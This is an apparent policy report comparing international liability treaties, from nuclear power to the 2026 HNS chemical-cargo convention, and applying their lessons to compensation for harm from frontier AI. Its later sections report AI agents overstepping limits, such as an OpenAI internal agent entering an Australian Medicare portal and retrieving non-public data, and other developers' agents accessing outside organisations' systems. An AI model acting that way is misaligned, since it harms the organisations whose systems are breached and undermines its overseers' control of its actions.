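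Accidents are an even weaker explanation for the date. In March 2025 the container ship *Solong* hit the anchored tanker *Stena Immaculate* off the English coast. IOPC Funds' *Date for entry into force of 2010 HNS Convention confirmed* (2026), which announced the convention's starting date, included a photograph of the two ships. But the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany had committed to ratifying together five years before the collision, and all four governments had set a date for it in October 2024. After the collision they ratified later than planned. Britain, whose coast was at risk, is not among the thirteen members. The collision also left plastic pellets, which the convention does not cover, on English beaches. The collision may have strengthened officials' support for the treaty, but nothing in the sequence of events shows that it brought ratification forward.

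Reporting tools fit the timing better. The online system was finished in September 2025, and officials from Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands tested it in The Hague seven weeks before the deposit. But the system cannot have been essential, because the four governments had already collected trial data under their own laws by October 2024. Having those laws and knowing how to obtain the figures probably mattered more.

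The four governments may have had motives they did not publish, but the most convincing explanation on the available evidence is that they had slowly built the means to report and wanted assurance that their neighbours' companies would pay too.

The shipping industry had no strong reason to resist the convention. ICS has supported it since 1996, and in early 2026 ICS and the insurers' association urged all states to join (ICS and International Group of P&I Clubs (2026)). Shipowners gain a fixed limit on their liability and share the cost of large accidents with cargo receivers. Some shipowners will still face greater liability, and UK P&I Club's *Will the 2010 HNS Convention ever see the light of day* warned of a "drastic" increase for owners of LNG ships and companies with title to their cargo.

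There is much less evidence that the chemical importers who finance the fund wanted it. They will owe levies only after an accident too large for the shipowner's insurance to cover, so for years they may pay little beyond the fund's running costs. The HNS case therefore only partly supports the idea that both industry and governments must expect a loss before a treaty can succeed. Governments expected one, shipowners preferred common rules, and importers faced a cost too small and uncertain to be worth opposing.

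### What coordination can and cannot do

Simultaneous ratification removes two reasons to wait. No government has to burden its own companies before its neighbours burden theirs, and each knows that its ratification will count towards entry into force rather than sit unused for another decade. Ratifying together suited these four states because they traded in the same region and could jointly supply the missing states and cargo. A small island state would have done little to help meet the threshold, whenever it ratified.

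The method is slow because the least prepared government sets the pace. More than six years passed between the first meeting in The Hague and the deposit. Members of the Paris Convention on nuclear liability were delayed even longer when EU states had to ratify its higher compensation amounts together. The HNS group had more freedom. France left early, and the others made the April deposit without waiting for Finland.

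Coordination also works only when governments are willing to join if others do. It could not have produced an offshore drilling treaty for Indonesia, because the states with large offshore industries did not want one on any terms.

Most of the world's largest trading nations, including the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, are still not among the thirteen members. Victims of a chemical spill on their coasts will have no claim on the fund. But their ships will need proof of insurance to carry these cargoes to a member's ports, and the IMO estimates that about 65,000 ships worldwide will require certificates.

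Some members also have to settle which liability limit applies to the shipowner. An older convention, which limits liability for maritime claims in general, lets states exclude HNS damage from its caps. According to West P&I, some HNS members had not done so by July 2026. If they do not exclude it before November 2027, their courts will have to decide which convention's limit applies.

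## What explains ratification across the cases

Ten of the twenty liability conventions that states have adopted since 1960 are in force, and the HNS Convention will be the eleventh. That is a better record than much of the literature suggests. In 2008, Sachs counted more than a dozen civil liability treaties, few of them in force, and called most of them "orphans". The difference comes largely from which treaties are counted. Five of the ten in force concern nuclear power, and a sixth, on space objects, makes states liable instead of companies. Outside nuclear power and space, only four of thirteen are in force: two on oil tankers, one on ships' fuel and one on genetically modified organisms.

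### Would the activity stop without a treaty?

Doeker and Gehring (1990) explained the treaties by the interests of the governments and industries that made them. In their view, the conventions removed obstacles that would have slowed or blocked a dangerous activity, and made it unnecessary to settle the same questions separately in each deal. Who paid depended on the industry's ability to bear the liability, which is why governments put public money into nuclear compensation and none into the tanker system.

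Half of the twenty conventions came after that article, so they can be used to test its theory. Waste traders, chemical plants and mines could operate without a treaty, and the three conventions written for their victims have failed, as the theory would predict. Doeker and Gehring also advised governments to write civil liability agreements for specific activities, and warned against transferring a regime to another field without studying that field's politics and economics. The Lugano Convention, which covered almost every dangerous activity, got no ratifications, but the fairly specific treaties on hazardous waste and industrial accidents also failed.

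The theory explains the timing of ratification less well, even for nuclear power. France and Belgium ratified the Paris Convention of 1960 in 1966, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Third Party Liability in the field of Nuclear Energy*. Norway followed in 1973, Italy and West Germany in 1975, and the Netherlands at the end of 1979. Austria and Luxembourg signed in 1960 but have never ratified. Italy was running an American reactor by 1964, eleven years before it ratified, so suppliers cannot always have insisted on ratification before selling. Suttenberg (2016) notes that the nuclear conventions are also meant to make national laws more alike, and a government can copy a convention's rules into its own law long before it ratifies.

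Even when industry wants a treaty, military concerns can keep a government from joining. According to Doeker and Gehring, the American shipping and nuclear industries both wanted the United States to sign the 1962 convention on nuclear ships, but it refused because the convention covered warships. The refusal surprised even the American delegation.

Doeker and Gehring therefore explain why states negotiated these treaties, and why the texts took the form they did, better than they explain which ones states ratified.

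### Sachs's three obstacles

Sachs focuses more on ratification, drawing on regime theory, the study of why states create and follow common rules. He names three obstacles: conflict between developed and developing states, high negotiating costs for low expected gains, and terms that states find too onerous.

The first obstacle was serious for hazardous waste, where African governments wanted a compensation fund and the exporting countries refused. That obstacle explains few of the other failures. European governments negotiated the Lugano Convention largely among themselves, and the nine states behind the offshore drilling convention were all rich and in north-western Europe. The treaty on genetically modified organisms entered into force despite a deep conflict between importing and exporting countries, although the conflict weakened the text.

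Onerous terms explain Lugano's failure well. They explain less about the Kyiv Protocol on industrial accidents, which has one member despite its liability caps and much narrower scope. The HNS Convention is even harder to explain by its terms, because governments ratified it although it requires them to track more than 2,000 substances. Its drafters had first removed some of the most burdensome duties, and the last group of governments then agreed to ratify together. Sachs had argued in 2008 that better results would require changes both to the content of liability treaties and to how states negotiate them. One success gives that argument only modest support, but he did make it before either change.

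The explanation that fits the widest range of cases is that governments expect to gain little from ratifying. Most have never had a large bill from an accident abroad, and a treaty offers them a small chance of compensation in exchange for work they must do now.

A general stagnation in treaty-making, unrelated to liability, would explain only some of the cases. Kravik (2021), in *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making*, finds that states still regularly seek new treaties but that the traditional great powers have become unable to agree on binding rules. He exempts the law of the sea, which has kept developing, and the relative success of shipping treaties fits that exception. But the offshore drilling, dangerous goods and Lugano conventions date from between 1977 and 1993, long before the stagnation he describes. Negotiators had also agreed on the text of every failed convention,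 so the difficulty arose at ratification. And the treaties on genetically modified organisms and chemical cargoes met their conditions for entry into force without the United States.

### Why a state may wait for others

A government can want a treaty and still have reason not to ratify it, as simple arithmetic with invented figures shows.

Suppose that a state faces a 1% chance each year of an accident abroad that does it $500 million of harm. Its expected loss is $5 million a year. Existing law would recover 30% of that loss. The treaty would recover 80%, but only if the accident started in a country that had also joined. If half the likely sources of harm are in member states, joining is worth

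0.01 × $500 million × (0.80 − 0.30) × 0.5 = $1.25 million a year.

If all the source states join, membership is worth $2.5 million a year to the state. Suppose membership also costs the state $2 million a year in reporting, supervision and insurance for its own companies. The state then loses $750,000 a year by joining when half the likely sources are in member states, and gains $500,000 a year when all of them are. It breaks even at 80%, so it waits until then to join.

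If other governments are in the same position, they all wait, even though they would all gain by joining together. Game theorists call this an assurance problem. No government wants to exploit the others, but each needs confidence that the others will act. One group of states could therefore ratify a treaty while another group with identical interests does not, so an unratified treaty is weak evidence that governments did not want it.

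Changes to the assumptions produce situations that resemble several of the real cases.

| Situation | Value of joining, per year | After the $2 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| Half the sources in member states | $1.25 million | −$0.75 million |
| All the sources in member states | $2.5 million | +$0.5 million |
| All the sources in member states, but a private scheme already recovers 60% | $1 million | −$1 million |
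| Half the sources in member states, after a disaster that leads the government to put the yearly chance at 3% | $3.75 million | +$1.75 million |

The third situation roughly matches that of the North Sea states in 1977, where victims could already claim under national law or from the drilling companies' own scheme. These states would have gained too little from a treaty to justify joining, even if everyone joined. The fourth shows why governments open negotiations after a disaster and why they may lose interest before ratification, since the same state goes back to waiting once its estimate falls back to 1%.

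The tanker conventions avoid much of the problem because the oil fund pays for damage in a member state regardless of the tanker's flag. In the example, a coastal state gets the full $2.5 million even if no source state has joined. The four governments that ratified the HNS Convention together in April 2026 chose a common date so that none would burden its companies before its neighbours burdened theirs.

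The calculation applies only to states that fear harm from abroad. A state whose companies cause the harm, and which has little to fear from others, would pay the $2 million and receive nothing, so it needs another reason to join. Doeker and Gehring give one, which is that the lack of a treaty can hold up the technology itself. If it delayed a reactor worth $50 million a year to the economy, that loss would far exceed every other figure in the calculation. The example also treats a state as one decision-maker, but the ministry that has to set up the reporting system is seldom the body that would receive the compensation.

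### The cases compared

The table compares twelve cases on the factors these explanations treat as important. The ratings are rough judgments about conditions while governments were negotiating the treaty or deciding whether to ratify it.

| Case | Victims' loss | Industry's loss without a treaty | Insurance | Private substitute | Administrative burden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (Paris) | Feared | High: suppliers held back | Only for low sums | Limited | Moderate | In force after 8 years |
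| Nuclear cargoes | Feared | High: shipowners refused them | Through the nuclear operator | Costly promises to shipowners | Low | In force after 4 years |
| Nuclear ships | Feared | Moderate: access to ports | Too small | None, but port agreements between states | Low | Not in force |
| Oil tankers | Recent and large | Moderate: closed straits, conflicting laws | Good | Yes, meant as temporary | Moderate | In force after 6 years |
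| Offshore drilling | Feared | Low | Good | Yes | Moderate | 0 of 4 ratifications |
| Space objects | Feared | None: governments ran the launches | Not required | None | Low | In force after 5 months |
| Dangerous activities (Lugano) | Scattered | Low | Doubtful | None | High | 0 of 3 ratifications |
| Hazardous waste | Real, mainly in poorer countries | Low | Required, little tested | None | Moderate | 12 of 20 ratifications |
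| Industrial accidents (Kyiv) | Recent, mainly in Hungary | Low | Required, little tested | None | Moderate | 1 of 16 ratifications |
| Attacks on aircraft | Recent, mainly in the United States | High in 2001, low by 2009 | Withdrawn in 2001, mostly back by 2009 | None, but state guarantees | Moderate | 10 of 35 ratifications |
| Genetically modified organisms | Mostly hypothetical | Low | Poor | Yes | Low | In force after 7 years |
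| Chemical cargoes (HNS) | Feared | Low | Good for shipowners | None | High | Due 31 years after adoption |

No single factor separates the successes from the failures. Tanker owners and North Sea drillers each had good insurance and a private compensation scheme, but only the tanker treaty entered into force. Insurance seems to matter mainly when a treaty requires someone to buy it. Underwriters were reluctant to insure damage from modified organisms, but the treaty on that damage doesn't require insurance. The 1984 draft of the HNS convention would have required shippers to buy a kind of insurance that did not exist, and delegates dropped the draft.

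Low ratification thresholds were not enough to bring unpopular treaties into force either. The conventions on nuclear ships, environmental damage (the Lugano Convention) and offshore drilling needed only two, three and four ratifications respectively, but none has entered into force. The treaty on genetically modified organisms received the forty ratifications it needed.

A shared perception of loss among industry and governments fits seven of the twelve cases at first sight. It was present for nuclear power, nuclear cargoes and oil tankers, and those treaties entered into force within eight years. It was missing for offshore drilling, Lugano, hazardous waste and industrial accidents. (The phrase is not Doeker and Gehring's, although their accounts of reactor suppliers and coastal states point in the same direction.)

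The other five cases fit this explanation poorly. The industry and the American government both wanted a treaty on nuclear ships until the text included warships. There was hardly any space industry at the time of the space treaty. Seed companies did not need the treaty on genetically modified organisms, and governments ratified it largely because it required so little.

Aviation does not fit neatly with the idea that a shared perception of loss helps explain ratification, because that perception existed in late 2001 but had faded by 2009. The idea could reasonably be revised to require that the perception last until ratification, but that would make it harder to disprove.

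The Kyiv Protocol casts doubt on how much timing matters. Negotiators finished it forty months after the Baia Mare spill. That was not much longer than governments took to write the first tanker convention after the *Torrey Canyon*, and far less time than the aviation treaties took, yet only Hungary ratified it. Drafting a treaty quickly does not help much if the loss fell mainly on one country. The failure fits the idea, because the mining companies expected to lose nothing. The twenty-four signatures are harder to explain, unless most governments signed as a gesture that had no consequences for them.

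The HNS Convention is the most important exception, since it has the demanding terms that the treaty on modified organisms lacks. The Maritime Executive's *New Hazmat Liability Convention Could Enter Into Force Next Year* (2026) described it to shipping readers as "a new layer of liability". Shipowners' representatives had supported the convention since 1996, but that did not bring it into force for three decades. Governments eventually ratified it even though the chemical industry was not going to lose its trade without it, so a shared perception of loss is not necessary for ratification. The fate of the nuclear ships convention suggests that it is not sufficient either.

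The idea also risks circular reasoning, because a perceived loss is easy to find once one knows that states ratified. A stricter test is whether an industry openly asked for a binding treaty before adoption and still wanted it while governments were deciding whether to ratify. Reactor suppliers meet both parts of this test, and airlines meet only the first. Shipowners meet both for the HNS Convention but waited thirty years anyway. Tanker owners do not clearly meet either, since they accepted strict liability on conditions and may mainly have wanted to avoid something worse. By this test, industry demand can speed up ratification, but it predicts ratification less reliably than the nuclear history suggests.

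### How much the comparison can bear

Twelve cases are few for testing five factors, because some combination of the factors can be found to fit every case. The cases are also not independent, since the nuclear conventions were modelled on one another and the HNS Convention on the tanker system. Doeker and Gehring grouped the treaties they studied into three categories and warned against generalising from so few.

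Most of the judgments also come from people who already knew the result. Aviation is a partial exception. IATA told the delegates in 2009 that their draft might be impossible to ratify. Soon after adoption, a journal article, *The ICAO Conventions on Liability for Third-Party Damage Caused by Aircraft*, said that the two treaties filled a visible gap but might never take effect because so many interested parties had objected. Seventeen years later, both warnings look sound. Nobody seems to have predicted that four governments would bring the HNS Convention into force in 2026.

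The comparison is also limited because the table includes only activities for which governments finished a treaty. In every row, someone wanted a treaty enough to see the negotiations through, so the comparison probably understates how much demand matters at the start. Many equally dangerous activities have no liability treaty. Negotiators of environmental treaties often postpone the subject, and Indonesia's request for a treaty on offshore drilling never reached a draft. Governments called for liability rules at Stockholm in 1972 and Rio de Janeiro in 1992, but the Convention on Biological Diversity's survey of the field found only a limited response.

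Some of these outcomes may also change. The HNS Convention looked like a failure for most of its history, and the Kyiv Protocol is younger now than the HNS Convention will be when it takes effect. But the HNS Convention kept gaining members, whereas the Kyiv Protocol has gained none since 2004, the aviation conventions none since 2018 and the Basel Protocol none since 2019.

### Conditions for starting a treaty and for ratifying it

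Negotiations usually began after a government had paid for an accident or a business had refused to go ahead. The clearest examples are Britain's clean-up bill and the reactor suppliers' demands. Sometimes, as with hazardous waste and modified organisms, governments negotiated without such pressure because they had promised in an earlier treaty to return to liability. The states that license the activity must also be willing to negotiate. Indonesia had a recent loss and a detailed proposal, but states with large offshore industries kept the subject off the IMO's agenda.

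The conditions that carry a finished text to ratification are different, and governments have met them in several combinations:

- The problem is still unsolved when governments decide. For airlines it was not, because insurers had come back, and EU members had their own directive instead of Lugano.
- A state gains by joining even if others stay out, as under the oil fund, or it can join at the same time as the neighbours whose companies compete with its own.
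- The states where accidents are likely to start have a reason of their own to join. Liberia's tankers needed insurance to enter members' ports anyway. Romania's mines faced no such pressure.
- Those who must pay can insure the risk or spread it through a fund.
- The treaty leaves military activities alone, or lets a government refuse to pay for them, as the space convention does in practice.

A treaty that imposes only light duties can be ratified without several of these conditions, as the treaty on modified organisms was, but victims gain little from it. A treaty with compulsory insurance and a compensation fund has to offer governments more, and so far only those for nuclear power, ships and their cargoes have done so.

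A third group of conditions speeds up ratification and entry into force without deciding whether they happen. These include low thresholds, reporting software, private schemes that pay victims until a treaty takes effect, and an organisation whose staff regularly press governments to ratify. Maritime Risk International's *Call to ratify treaty* reports that the IMO, the IOPC Funds and ITOPF, which advises on ship pollution on behalf of tanker owners, jointly urged governments to ratify the HNS Convention. The 1997 UN convention on shared rivers, which is not a liability treaty, long had no such organisation. In the UN Watercourses Convention's *The barriers to entry into force*, the treaty's supporters list "lack of a champion" among the causes of delay. The environmental group WWF began a campaign for the convention in 2006, and it entered into force in 2014.

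A persistent secretariat still depends on what governments want, as Indonesia's failed request to the IMO showed.

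## Who bears losses from frontier AI and who wants a treaty

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into computer systems in other countries. This kind of incident has led to liability talks in the past. But the publicly reported losses are small, and developers sell their models without waiting for a treaty.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an agent OpenAI was running internally got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the event, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

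OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted data. Australia's known losses are mainly the time officials spent confirming the weakness, repairing the portal and reviewing what had happened.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that there would "obviously be legal consequences", quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). By November he called the direct implications "minor". The federal police said that month that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a safety regulator, large penalties and a new criminal offence, but no claim for compensation.

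Prosecutors would have struggled in any case. The lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot intend anything, so they would have had to prove intention or knowledge on the part of the company. A civil negligence claim would not require intention, but Services Australia would still have to prove that OpenAI's carelessness had caused a measurable loss. A treaty with strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, but it would not make the loss any larger. Canada, by comparison, had a large clean-up bill after Cosmos 954.

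OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that Australia might never have learned of the breach by itself, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Victims cannot claim for harm they don't know about, so it makes sense for Australia to work on compulsory reporting first, even if it wants compensation rules later.

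### Other breaches and larger claims

By October 2026 OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents had done things nobody intended. It told Information Age and other media that it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for further cases. OpenAI is spending this money to investigate its own models, and none of it goes to victims.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models for other developers. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations, according to the law firm Sibenco. Meta and Google have disclosed breaches too. It is unclear how much these incidents cost the victims or whether the developers paid them anything. A hacked company may prefer to settle privately, because a lawsuit would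 draw attention to its own security. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so a dispute between them would not need a treaty.

Responsibility is harder to establish when criminals or foreign governments deliberately use AI models to cause harm. Late in 2026 someone attacked the computer systems of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The government believes AI tools were used, but investigators have not identified the attackers, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If a treaty made developers liable, the department would have to show whose model the attackers had used, evidence that OpenAI itself supplied in the Medicare case.

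The largest payments so far have been for harms unrelated to hacking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had copied. Families have sued OpenAI and the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicides of teenagers. These claimants could sue American companies in American courts, and the authors obtained their settlement without a new treaty.

Copyright holders are also the best organised claimants in Australia. A parliamentary committee on AI made 46 recommendations in its final report. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the report, and the only compensation it mentions is for people whose work developers use to train models.

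### What developers have asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents. At the time, each company could decide whether to tell the authorities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* quotes Kwon as saying, "The representatives of society need to make more decisions."

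Both companies had a reason to be helpful because they were waiting for clearance for large Australian data centres where they had agreed to be the main buyers of computing power. Australia therefore had some influence over them, whereas Indonesia had almost none over the company that ran the Montara oil well. The Australian government plans to require developers to report incidents quickly and allow independent checks of their models. It could in principle also require them to hold insurance.

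In the United States, developers have been more concerned with state laws. In 2024 OpenAI and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have let the state's attorney general sue developers over catastrophes. Anthropic proposed amendments to make the bill rely less on enforcement before a disaster and more on liability after one. The governor vetoed the bill. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect developers from state rules on frontier models in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

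OpenAI has also supported a limit on liability. In April 2026 Wired reported that the company was backing an Illinois bill to shield developers from claims over the deaths or serious injuries of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill would protect developers that had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it.

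Reactor suppliers in the 1950s also got liability protection first in American law, but they then needed it abroad. AI companies already sell to customers in most of the world without it.

In February 2026, executives from Meta and Microsoft told British parliamentarians that they would welcome more harmonised standards worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. Microsoft's Ginny Badanes complained about the variety of national approaches, a worry tanker owners shared before the oil conventions. But the executives were discussing safety and human rights standards, which a country can adopt without changing who pays victims.

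### Whether liability has slowed sales

Some business customers hesitated to use AI because they feared copyright claims, so in 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI promised to cover many of those claims. Here the suppliers protect their customers, the reverse of the nuclear industry, where plant operators protected their suppliers. The promises removed an obstacle to sales without government help.

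OpenAI's standard consumer terms limit what it owes a user to $100 or the past twelve months' fees, whichever is greater. A business that builds an application on another company's model may therefore have to compensate its own customers without being able to recover the money from the developer. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls such businesses the "squeezed middle".

Investors have not been deterred either. Anthropic was preparing to sell more than $100 billion of shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece that draws on press reports. In its draft prospectus, the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It had also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years. Investors would hardly value the company so highly if they expected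 claims to ruin it. They may also be relying on limited liability, which caps a shareholder's loss at the price of the shares.

Companies have held products back because of laws other than liability law. In 2024, for example, Meta withheld a model from the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation, in a dispute that was mainly about data protection.

### Insurers exclude AI and sell new policies

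Insurers have started to withdraw cover for AI, though more gradually than they did for airlines in 2001. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

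Insurers can accept a single large claim more easily than thousands of claims at once. If many businesses use the same model and it develops a fault, they may all claim in the same week. Terrorism insurers face a similar problem.

Other insurers see a new market. Munich Re has offered cover for the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began backing a policy from the start-up Armilla for losses caused by faulty AI tools. These policies mostly protect businesses that use or sell particular applications, which the insurer can test before setting a price.

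Developers of frontier models can buy much less insurance than they might need. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was lower. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was five times the $300 million figure. According to the same report, both companies were considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims.

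This shortage has not created the pressure that airlines faced in 2001, because a developer can release a model without liability insurance. When insurers exclude AI, the developer bears more of the risk, and victims also bear more if the developer cannot pay.

Insurance exclusions could affect customers sooner. A hospital whose insurer refuses to cover AI mistakes may stop using AI, and the developer would lose a customer. If enough customers did the same, developers might want a system that made the risk insurable. At present, national law or a better contract could solve most of the hospital's problem without a treaty.

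### Europe dropped one directive and widened another

The European Union has come closer than anyone else to common rules on compensation for harm caused by AI. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims with claims under national law. Victims would still have had to prove that someone was at fault, but the directive would have made the rest of the case easier.

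Suppose an AI system wrongly rejects a qualified job applicant. If EU law classed the system as high-risk, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about it. If the applicant then proved that the company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that this breach caused the system's decision, unless the company disproved the link. For other systems, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult for the applicant to prove.

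In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Many governments and businesses had questioned whether Europe needed the proposal in addition to the AI Act, which regulates safety, and the new rules on defective products. The Commission was also trying to reduce regulation, and the American government was criticising European technology laws. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, opposed the withdrawal. European governments failed to agree on the proposal even though it dealt with rules of evidence and did not include a fund or compulsory insurance.

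The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

| | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Fault, under national law | Strict liability for defective products |
| Who can claim | People and organisations | People only |
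| Damage | Whatever national law covers | Death, injury, and damage to property or data, except for property used exclusively for work and data used for work |
| Help with evidence | Disclosure for high-risk systems, some presumptions about causation | Disclosure, some presumptions about defects and causation |
| Cap | None | None |

The revised directive gives people harmed by foreign manufacturers' products someone to sue in Europe. If an American company sells a defective AI product, the victim can usually claim from its importer or authorised representative as well as from the company. The EU can impose this rule because companies want access to its market. The United States used access to its own market in much the same way to impose rules on oil tankers.

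The directive would not have helped the known victims of 2026, even if they had been in Europe, because only people can claim under it, and Services Australia and Hugging Face are organisations. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was also an internal model that OpenAI had not put on the market. Strict liability for products therefore does not cover accidents during development, when a model may have fewer safeguards than the public version.

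### American, British and Australian law

Most leading AI developers are American, so American law matters to victims everywhere. Congress has not passed a general law on AI liability. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would let victims sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. Without such a law, victims depend on state law, mainly the rules on negligence and defective products, and judges are still deciding how far software counts as a product.

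U.S. states have written their own rules. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system acted autonomously. California also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Under both safety laws, the state collects the penalties and victims get no new right to compensation. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

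Foreign victims can already sue in the United States, although a judge may decide that a foreign court is more suitable. They can also sue at home and ask a court in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, to enforce the judgment. California courts will enforce many foreign judgments for damages, but not fines. A treaty would make enforcement more certain and could add strict liability. Even without one, victims would be pursuing a rich company in a country with working courts, so they would be in a much better position than Hungary was after the Baia Mare spill.

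In Britain, lawyers and politicians disagree about how much the law needs to change. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that advises on new technology, concluded that existing English law can deal with harm caused by AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* explains that an AI system cannot itself be liable. Nor is an employer responsible for an AI system as it is for an employee. A victim usually has to prove that a person or company was careless.

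A House of Commons committee listed inadequate liability arrangements and routes to redress among ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. It wants the government to clarify who is responsible at each stage, from the developer of a model to the business that uses it. The committee had earlier called the lack of liability for software companies a threat to national security, according to The Record's *Software companies must be held liable for British economic security, say MPs*.

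Australia has concentrated on punishment and prevention. Officials are considering a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that The Guardian listed six duties the government might impose on developers, including managing risks, reporting incidents and allowing independent evaluation. None of the six is a duty to compensate victims. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

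### International agreements without compensation

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding treaty on AI. Article 9 requires its members to ensure accountability for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for violations of human rights, but only as far as a state's other international obligations already require them. The convention leaves compensation to national law, as the treaty on genetically modified organisms does. It does not name a liable party, set an amount, require insurance or create a fund.

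The agreements of September 2026 are further from a liability convention. Six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Published accounts describe internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but no duty to compensate anyone. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Their public statements covered warning each other but did not mention paying for damage. A working channel could still help a government find out sooner that a foreign model had caused harm.

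Other governments want to go further, though again mainly to prevent accidents. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments and an international agency, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. Britain hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027. Its four proposals cover human control, openness about risks, independent assessment and public benefit, according to IBTimes UK.

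Two American commentators have suggested that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil could join EU members in pressing for safer models by closing their markets to developers that refuse testing and audits (PYMNTS, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, 2026). Coastal states had a similar power over tankers, which helped make the oil conventions work.

Insurance and compensation funds assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and Common Dreams objects that nobody could after a catastrophic accident. This is a serious argument for putting prevention first, but it is much weaker for a breached portal, a corrupted database or a hospital closed for a week. Governments could pursue safety rules for catastrophes and compensation for ordinary losses at the same time. So far they have put most of their diplomatic effort into safety, and the House of Commons committee warned that even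 a safety treaty must not delay protection at home.

### Who would be worse off without a treaty

Developers currently have the weakest reason to want a liability treaty. They can sell abroad without one, and those that want protection from claims can ask American lawmakers for it. A treaty with a low cap might suit them if several large markets adopted harsh and conflicting liability rules. The EU made that less likely in the near term when it withdrew its AI Liability Directive.

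Insurers can exclude a risk or sell a policy with a low limit. They would benefit from better information about accidents, which national reporting laws could provide.

Governments that have suffered breaches see a danger, but compensation would not remove most of it. Australia wants to know when an agent has entered its systems and to prevent further intrusions. Paying it for a few weeks of officials' time would not help with either. The United States would have to persuade its companies to accept new duties that would mostly benefit foreigners, as Britain and Norway would have had to do for Indonesia.

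People and small organisations outside the United States have the most to gain from a treaty. If an American company's AI agent destroyed a Kenyan clinic's records, the clinic might be unable to afford a lawsuit in California or to prove what had gone wrong inside the developer's systems. A treaty that imposed strict liability and allowed claims in local courts would help it considerably. But no organisation represents such victims in international negotiations, and some may not know that an AI agent caused their loss.

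## What an AI liability treaty could contain and what would have to change first

No government appears to have proposed a liability convention for frontier AI. Lawyers, researchers and campaigners have published designs for most of the parts such a convention would need, but the detailed designs are for national laws, and work on cross-border compensation mostly explains why it would be difficult.

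### National designs

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) contains the proposal closest to the nuclear conventions. Under it, developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law could define such events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure or the target, such as a power grid. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap, and it would have to carry insurance.

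Trout would set the cap far higher than in the nuclear treaties and well above what developers could pay. Bankruptcy already limits a company's liability in practice to what it owns. Trout argues that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers less active but no more careful, though that figure is an illustration with no calculation behind it.

Compulsory insurance would also correct for the possibility that the most successful developers are those that most underestimate the danger, because a premium turns a distant, uncertain loss into a bill they must pay now. Trout expects insurers to pool their money, inspect developers and lobby for stricter rules, as they did in American nuclear power. The nuclear industry also has a self-regulatory body, which once got two executives dismissed by showing their company's board the warnings the pair had ignored.

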